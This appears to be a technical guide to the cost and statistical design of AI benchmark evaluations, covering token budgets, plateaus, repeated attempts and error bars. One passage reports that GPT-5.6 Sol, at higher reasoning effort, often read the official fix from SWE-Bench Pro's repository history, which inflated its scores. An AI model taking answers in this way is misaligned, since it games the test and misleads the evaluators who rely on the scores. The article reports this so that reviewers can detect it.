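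The 100-turn attempt priced earlier cost about $9.70 at GPT-6 Astra's September prices. If a different scaffold sent the model whole web pages instead of short extracts, so that each turn added 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the attempt would cost about $34, even though the model would still write the same 50,000 tokens in total. If the scaffold also put something that changes, such as the current time, at the start of every request, the provider couldn't reuse any of the history and the cost would rise to $260, which is 27 times the original.

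Measured differences can be just as large. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, by a project named Exgentic, that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the spread mainly to the scaffold. Another of its examples is weaker evidence because the models also differed. On Online Mind2Web, the scaffold Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while the scaffold SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. The model may account for some of that ninefold difference in cost.

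### When graders and chips add to the bill

Some benchmarks need more than tokens for the model. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge model then checks the work against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face estimates the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500, based on OpenAI's o1, which is now an old model:

| Item | Per paper | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
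| Tokens for the o1 agent | $400 | $8,000 |
| Grading by o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 |
| 12 hours on an A10 graphics chip at $1.50 an hour | $18 | $360 |

The items add up to $9,680, close to the rounded figure. The choice of judge affects the bill more than the chips do. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the agent's work. OpenAI also made a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code, without running it, and costs about $4,200.

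Renting chips accounts for about half the cost of running MLE-bench, which enters agents in 75 past data-science competitions. Each attempt can occupy a chip for 24 hours, so one pass through all 75 can take 1,800 hours and cost $2,700. Tokens for o1-preview, an early version of o1, brought the total to roughly $5,500. A cheaper model would reduce the token bill but not the rental bill, because the agents use the chips to train models of their own. Budgets for such benchmarks based on token prices alone will be far too low.

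### When the cheaper model costs more

People usually compare models by list price. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (March 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how well that works, using eight models and nine sets of questions that covered mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, factual knowledge and ordinary chat. They ran each model with full reasoning on, counted the tokens and calculated the bill. They defined list price as the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens.

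Eight models make 28 pairs, so nine sets of questions gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. The share ranged from 10.7% on ArenaHard, a set of chat questions, to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These are the four most expensive models, with their totals for all nine sets:

| Model | List price (input plus output) | Actual cost |
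|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |

Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more to run. On MMLU-Pro alone it cost $219.50, more than six times GPT-5.2's $35.10. The study's largest such reversal was 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku apparently ran without extended reasoning, though, so the sixfold gap is a fairer comparison.

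Which model cost more also depended on the benchmark. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5.2 cost $68.70 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.20. On AIME, the mathematics competition, Opus cost more, at $9.45 against $6.19 for GPT-5.2. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the cheaper model on one benchmark will also be cheaper on the next.

Chen and colleagues traced most of the reversals to reasoning tokens. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer by a similar method and wrote final answers of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token.

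To check this across the whole study, they set the price of every reasoning token to zero and ranked the models by cost again. The average number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set of questions, a drop of 70%. They also report the result as Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. For eight models without ties it is

```
τ = 1 − 2 × (number of reversed pairs) / 28
```

It equals 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average rose from 0.563 to 0.873. This is the same improvement measured on a different scale, so it isn't additional evidence.

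The method shows where the money went, but not whether reasoning tokens would cause the same reversals under other conditions. All the models ran at full reasoning, and a lower effort setting could change their order. The cost formula has no separate price for cached input, and the study did not include long agent runs, where the number of turns can affect cost more than the length of the reasoning.

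A low token count doesn't guarantee a low bill either. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 48 million output tokens on an older version of the Intelligence Index and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 92 million, but Opus cost $1,498 to test and Gemini $1,201. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model wrote 10–30% more output tokens than the old one but cost 31% less per task. Both models had the same input and output prices, so the saving must have come from the input side, where OpenAI had halved the price of cached tokens.

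### Budgeting for a range of costs

The cost of even a single query varies from run to run. When Chen and colleagues sent the same query to the same model several times, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. They also tried to predict a query's cost from the cost of similar queries, but the predictions were poor for models whose token use varied a lot. Some of this variation is due to chance, so no predictor can eliminate the error entirely.

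This is less of a problem for a whole benchmark, because high and low costs partly cancel out. If the standard deviation of the cost per attempt is as large as the average, the total for 1,000 independent attempts has a standard deviation of about 3%, and the total for 91 attempts about 10%. For most reviewers, the larger risk is misjudging the average, as anyone who budgeted for Fable 5.2 from Fable 5.1's costs would have done.

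The obvious remedy is a pilot: a random sample of the tasks, run with the exact model, effort setting and scaffold of the full test. If m tasks in the pilot have a standard deviation of s dollars and r tasks remain, the standard error of the forecast is approximately

```
standard error = s × √( r + r² / m )
```

If a pilot of 20 tasks from a 100-task agentic benchmark costs an average of $10 per task, with a standard deviation of $15, the expected total for the full benchmark is $1,000, with a standard error of $300. Adding a reserve of two standard errors brings the budget to $1,600. With a pilot of 40 tasks and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error falls to about $184 and the budget to about $1,370. The larger pilot adds nothing to the total cost if the protocol stays the same, because its attempts count towards the full evaluation.

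The formula can still set the reserve too low because a few agent runs may be very long. At the same prices, the example attempt that costs $9.70 for 100 turns would cost about $148 if it ran to AA-Briefcase's 500-turn limit. If 2% of tasks run that long, a pilot of 20 tasks has a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Few reviewers would set aside the $14,800 needed for every task to reach the limit when the test should cost $1,000. They can instead lower the limit on turns or dollars per attempt, but a tight limit can also lower the score.

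The reserve also has to cover repeated runs. Hugging Face reports that roughly 40% of HAL's runs on two benchmarks hit errors in the test environment. In December 2025, HAL had to remove one of its scaffolds after finding that the scaffold leaked test data. A reviewer in that position pays for the discarded runs and again for their replacements. By then, prices may have changed or the developer may have replaced the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol when it was a week old.

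## Does a larger budget change what an evaluation finds?

A model that fails at a tight token limit might have solved the task with a larger budget, and how often that happens depends on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than evaluations usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two of the five main benchmarks and by about one point or less on the other three. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

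### Raising the cap on five benchmarks

The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Of the benchmarks, TerminalBench tests software work at a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests it in real code repositories. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many subjects. HealthBench has medical conversations, which a judge model grades against criteria that doctors wrote. The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote.

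Each model made ten attempts at every task, five in each of two conditions. In both, it could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. In the first condition, the model was told whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended with the first correct one. In the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved. When the history grew too long, the model replaced older turns with a summary. An attempt also ended early if a judge model found that the last three or more submissions all meant the same thing. The experiment covered 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

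The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the new cap. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
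| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain. It covers only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have been trained on some of these public problems. The ± figures are probably standard deviations across the six models. If so, at least one model gained more than 20 points on FrontierMath, because the scoring method rules out losses.

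TerminalBench's small gain is misleading, because the new cap was only 37% above the usual budget. Its scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget than those on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain must come below 7.3 million tokens, where the table starts. The 7.3 million figure is for TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. A reviewer who used a budget near the bottom of the usual range would underestimate the score by much more than one point.

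Readers often can't tell which budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks in their study, including developers' own reports, and 42 gave no token limit.

### What counts as a plateau

A capability curve plots a model's score against its inference budget. Measuring one sounds expensive, but a reviewer doesn't need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt to the cap and noted the token count at which it first reached its best score:

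```
score of attempt i at budget t = its best score, if it had reached it by token t
                               = 0 otherwise

capability curve at t          = average over all attempts
```

An attempt that finds the right answer after 3 million tokens counts as a success only at budgets of at least that size. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that an agent expecting to work for a day may choose a different strategy from one expecting to work for a week (METR, 2026).

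The curve also can't fall, because an attempt keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the condition without feedback, the model receives no information about which of its answers earned the credit. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves therefore reflect the best answer a model finds within a budget, which may be better than the one it would hand in.

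A plateau is the part of the curve where more budget no longer raises the score noticeably. The test for one uses the last doubling of the budget:

```
growth at the cap = ( score at cap − score at half the cap ) / log10(2)
```

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must add less than 0.3 points to count as a plateau, which is a strict standard for a small benchmark. In one feedback condition, a model made 60 attempts at FrontierMath, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 per tenfold increase. On TerminalBench, with 430 attempts, two successes in that half are enough to put a model above the threshold.

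By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, while on HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while most of the newer ones kept improving at larger budgets.

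On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in inference budget, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A low cap therefore removes more of the newer models' successes and makes progress look slower than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the gain depended little on a model's age.

Feedback affected the curves too. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer whose tests fail, but few people with a hard question in classics have anyone to tell them their answer is wrong. A reviewer who quotes the higher figure should say that the model received feedback.

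### Why a fixed cap stops the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens, so a cap affects them most. AISI compared token use with the time a skilled person would need, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. For each task it took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The relationship was roughly a power law:

```
tokens needed = c × (human time)^a,    with a between about 0.7 and 1.0
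```

Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. A task ten times longer would take between 10^0.7 and 10^1.0 times as many, or 10 to 20 million. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a model can finish the first task but would fail the second however capable it was, because it would have only an eighth to a quarter of the tokens it needs.

AISI describes this work as forthcoming, and there are reasons to treat the exponent as provisional. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Tasks that no agent solved can't appear in the data, and they may be the ones that need the most tokens. AISI's own illustration also rises faster than the formula. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by roughly a thousand in the illustration, but by only 40 in the formula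 with an exponent of 1.0.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* would not call it inference scaling if an agent's costs grow in proportion to a person's, because the extra tokens are the work that a bigger task takes. On a benchmark with tasks of many lengths, scores could then rise smoothly with the budget even if extra thinking never helped on any single task. In both cases, the cap limits how long a task the model can finish, so the reviewer has the same problem.

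In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, increasing the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in this horizon was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

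Running out of tokens was only one of the things that limited the models. If it had been the only one, the power law implies that a budget 20 times larger would have extended the horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon increased sevenfold. Long tasks are presumably harder in other ways too, and a model can fail them before it runs out of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rates behind these horizons rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget, and that around 8% of the tasks were solved only when models used between 10 million and 50 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed one much longer exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

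A low cap can still be useful for ranking models. METR quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on AISI's cybersecurity tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons. The cap helps distinguish the models, but the resulting time horizons apply only at that budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The o3 test did not show whether fewer, longer attempts would have done as well. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one attempt that could use an entire fixed budget with ten independent attempts that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

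| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The percentages are averages across the models at each benchmark's cap. HealthBench answers are not simply right or wrong, so a success there is a score above 0.38, the median.

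To see why the benchmarks differ, let p(b) be the chance that an attempt with b tokens solves a particular task. With a total budget B, the chance that at least one of ten short attempts succeeds is

```
1 − ( 1 − p(B/10) )^10
```

Suppose one long attempt has a 60% chance of success. Ten short attempts, each with a tenth of the budget, are more likely to produce at least one success if each has a chance above about 9%. Short attempts at an exam question can easily reach that rate, because a model can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens, and a fresh start may lead it to a different idea. In a software task, every new attempt has to repeat the work of exploring the files, setting up tools and running tests. If a tenth of the budget is barely enough for this preparation and each short attempt has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is only 40%.

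The last column of the table fits this explanation. Ten attempts overtake one when each has about 2,300 tokens on HealthBench, 22,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and between 500,000 and 3 million on the other three. If splitting the budget ten ways would leave each attempt with less than that, a reviewer will do better with a single long attempt.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but there were only 12 tasks, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

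The HealthBench gain is probably too large. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. These errors can inflate the gain because one mistakenly high score among ten is enough to count as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often, but that argument applies to averages. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the 19-point gain there is much more reliable.

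The comparison also assumes that there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Software tests can do that, but for many questions a reviewer has to choose among ten answers without knowing which is right. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that METR quotes, found that majority voting and similar methods stop improving after several hundred samples, even where the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

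### How far out is the plateau?

If every curve of score against budget levelled off at an affordable point, reviewers could find that point and test there. METR calls the result the score at a practical plateau, and notes that it is undefined if the curve never flattens. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that for capable models the plateau is often at too large a budget to measure. According to Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, longer chains of thought, better scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents all raise scores with more computation, so a single score doesn't show what a model can do. Brown wants evaluations to report performance against compute instead, and also proposes a way to project high-budget scores from lower-budget runs.

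Time is an obstacle as well as money. Palazzolo quotes Brown in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* as saying that models will soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". A reviewer looking for such a model's plateau would have to wait just as long, and the developer might release a successor before the test was over.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and its version must give exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, so they would have stopped this run long before it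 finished.

Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, 20 times AISI's cap for its cybersecurity tasks. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so the 19-day run would exceed its time limit.

Even so, no model solved any of the largest programs in the original study. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* gives overall success rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The results don't show whether the models had reached their limit on the largest programs or needed even more tokens, which is Brown's point. The successes may also partly reflect memorisation, since the models had probably seen many of the original programs in training. Epoch AI found that memorisation did not dominate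 the results but could not rule it out.

HealthBench is weaker evidence against Brown than it first appears. Its curves went flat within 16,000 tokens and stayed flat up to a cap of 10 million. But in the condition without feedback, every attempt ended before the cap because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, so the flat curve is little evidence of what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve. Ten fresh starts raised the success rate considerably, though judge errors may account for part of the increase. Performance on HealthBench therefore plateaus early in one long attempt, but may plateau much later when the budget is used in other ways.

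*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides broader evidence of plateaus, from published scores on several benchmarks. In every half-year of model releases, the average score of the top ten models levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens. But the analysis compares different models, and a model that uses unusually many tokens may simply be less efficient. Ruiloba Portilla calls part of the method "naive". In the same data, the most useful token budget grew over time on most benchmarks, as Brown would expect.

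AISI cautioned that METR's results suggest scores on some software tasks may stop rising at high budgets. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million tokens suggests the same.

Brown's argument therefore holds best for long tasks on which an agent can check its own work, such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. On these tasks, a score from a low cap is a lower bound, and reviewers should report it as one. On HealthBench, and on SWE-Bench Pro at its usual upper limit, a reviewer can save money by staying at the usual budget with little effect on the result, if the model gets a single long attempt. The usual budget can be too small even for short questions, since scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 12 points beyond it. A plateau measured on last year's model is weak evidence for this year's, so reviewers need to repeat the check on newer models. None of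 the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment is current.

### When more reasoning doesn't help

Another group of studies seems to contradict the rising curves. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared reasoning effort settings for three 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but in a figure caption they claim only that it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a split at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time. The results are therefore only weak evidence that more reasoning harmed these models, though they do show that it often failed to help.

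Newer models seem to benefit more from larger budgets, with exceptions. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, found that going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, with no clear benefit for the other models. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of the episodes in the harder condition at low effort and 90% at high effort. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), by contrast, the clearest effect of higher effort was greater resource use, and the agents' results improved on only some measures.

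*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives the best-explained case of higher effort lowering a model's score. High effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered the score of the sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7 points. On 28 tasks that tested whether an agent would notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort, Kimi wrote 26% more output tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where the unassigned problem was.

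Some apparent losses at higher effort are only noise. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models at several effort settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", the next setting up. At "xhigh" it failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed, a split that chance would often produce. They ran each agentic task only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

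These results are compatible with AISI's rising curves because effort settings and token caps work differently. An effort setting changes how a model works from the start, so it can make the model perform worse. Raising a token cap only lets the model continue, and AISI's scoring keeps any earlier successes. McFadyen and colleagues kept effort at a fixed high setting and limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, so their larger budgets mostly allowed more steps and more submissions. A reviewer looking for a model's best score needs a generous cap, but the top effort setting may not produce that score, as Claude Fable 5.1's results on the Intelligence Index showed.

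More effort can also raise a model's score by leading it to find the answer instead of working it out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the history of each code repository can contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. At their highest effort settings, all eight models scored lower on the corrected version. A reviewer has to read the logs to see how the model got its answers before treating a gain from extra computation as a gain in ability.

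## How many attempts does a trustworthy result need?

Reviewers have to decide how many times to repeat each task, because a model can pass it once and fail it the next time under identical settings. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third on an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software.

Such swings partly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but the remaining variation can still exceed the differences that people care about. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks each token). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

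Temperature zero should make a model pick its most likely token every time, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change some choices. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and fixed the bug only in the second.

The number of runs it takes to tell two agents apart depends on the spread between runs:

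```
runs per agent = 15.7 × ( standard deviation between runs / difference to detect )²
```

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, so each agent needs nine runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. At $1.84 per attempt, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 36 runs of 500 tasks would cost about $33,000 per agent.

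A company that tests agents on a single task of its own can't average over tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons using three runs per pairing put the weaker one ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

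### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Besides pass@k, which needs only one success, repeated attempts let reviewers estimate pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task with a success chance of p per attempt,

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

If a model solves a task 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.9%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 1.7%. Pass@8 is relevant when software tests can pick out the attempt that worked, and pass^8 matters for an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking.

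*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed about 61% of its retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-4o would have completed only 1.9% of them all eight times. The table shows the same comparison for two of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents.

| Model and benchmark | k | One attempt | All k attempts | All k, if tasks were equally hard |
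|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61% | 25% | 1.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Scores on real benchmarks fall less steeply because tasks differ in difficulty, and a model's successes come mostly from tasks that it nearly always solves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the mixed tasks, its average score would be 50% and its pass^8 would still be about 33%.

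A reviewer can't get pass^k by raising the benchmark's average score to the power k, and doing this task by task gives a slightly wrong answer too. With m attempts at a task and c successes, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)              averaged over tasks
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)      averaged over tasks
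```

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. For six successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is C(6, 2)/C(10, 2) = 15/45, or 33%, while squaring 60% would give 36%. The formula requires at least k attempts per task, so five runs aren't enough to calculate pass^8.

Models with higher average scores are not necessarily much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times per task on two benchmarks. Even the newest models often got different results on the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this may be partly because a model that always fails a task also counts as consistent.

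### What a repeat does to the error bar

The uncertainty in an average score comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain and from luck within each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. For n tasks with k attempts each,

```
variance of the score = ( between-task variance + within-task variance / k ) / n
```

The between-task variance measures how much the success chance p differs from task to task. The within-task variance is the average of p × (1 − p), which is zero if each task either always passes or always fails. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the within-task part, while adding tasks shrinks both.

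In Miller's example the success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 2.9 |
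| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

One attempt at each of 400 tasks gives a smaller error than any number of attempts at 100.

Repeats can help even less in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed or failed all five times on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the error bars by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature and short, single-response tasks, so agents may vary more. The spread between Bjarnason and colleagues' runs implies that unlimited repeats would narrow the error bars by about 14% for Devstral-2 but about 29% for DeepSWE-preview.

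The formula also gives a wrong result if the reviewer miscounts n. Treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results made Zhou and colleagues' error bars about half as wide as they should be for new problems. Counting related tasks as independent causes the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that the score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

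Small benchmarks need different methods of estimating error. If a model passes all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives, including Bayesian ones, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Comparing two models

Repeats are more useful when a reviewer wants to know which of two models is better. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting the scores task by task removes much of the between-task variation. The random variation between attempts at the same task remains, and repeats reduce it. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one attempt per task to ten for both models lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

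In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in task-by-task comparisons, the noise from a model's varying answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models task by task and averaging over repeated attempts reduced the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' low ceiling, which applies to one model's score rather than a comparison between two.

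### The best number of repeats

With a fixed budget, more attempts per task mean fewer tasks. Suppose that a new task costs c_t to write and check, and that an attempt costs c_r. A budget B then pays for

```
n = B / ( c_t + k × c_r )
```

tasks. Putting this into the error formula gives

```
variance = ( between + within / k ) × ( c_t + k × c_r ) / B
```

When multiplied out, only two terms depend on k. One is between × c_r × k, which grows with k, and the other is within × c_t / k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

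```
best k = √( within / between × c_t / c_r )
```

The next table assumes a $50,000 budget, $500 for each new task, an average score of 50%, and equal variance within and between tasks.

| Cost per attempt | Best k | Tasks the budget buys | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 71 | 98 | 3.6 |
| $1 | 22 | 95 | 3.7 |
| $10 | 7 | 87 | 4.1 |
| $100 | 2 | 71 | 5.1 |
| $500 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |

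As attempts get more expensive, evaluators should make fewer per task, and they also end up with fewer tasks. The variance between tasks is usually smaller when comparing two models than when scoring one, so the best number of attempts per task is higher.

The number of attempts doesn't have to be exact. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, making five runs when 16 would have been best widened the error bars by only 1.3%. But a reviewer needs two or three attempts on at least some tasks to estimate the two variances.

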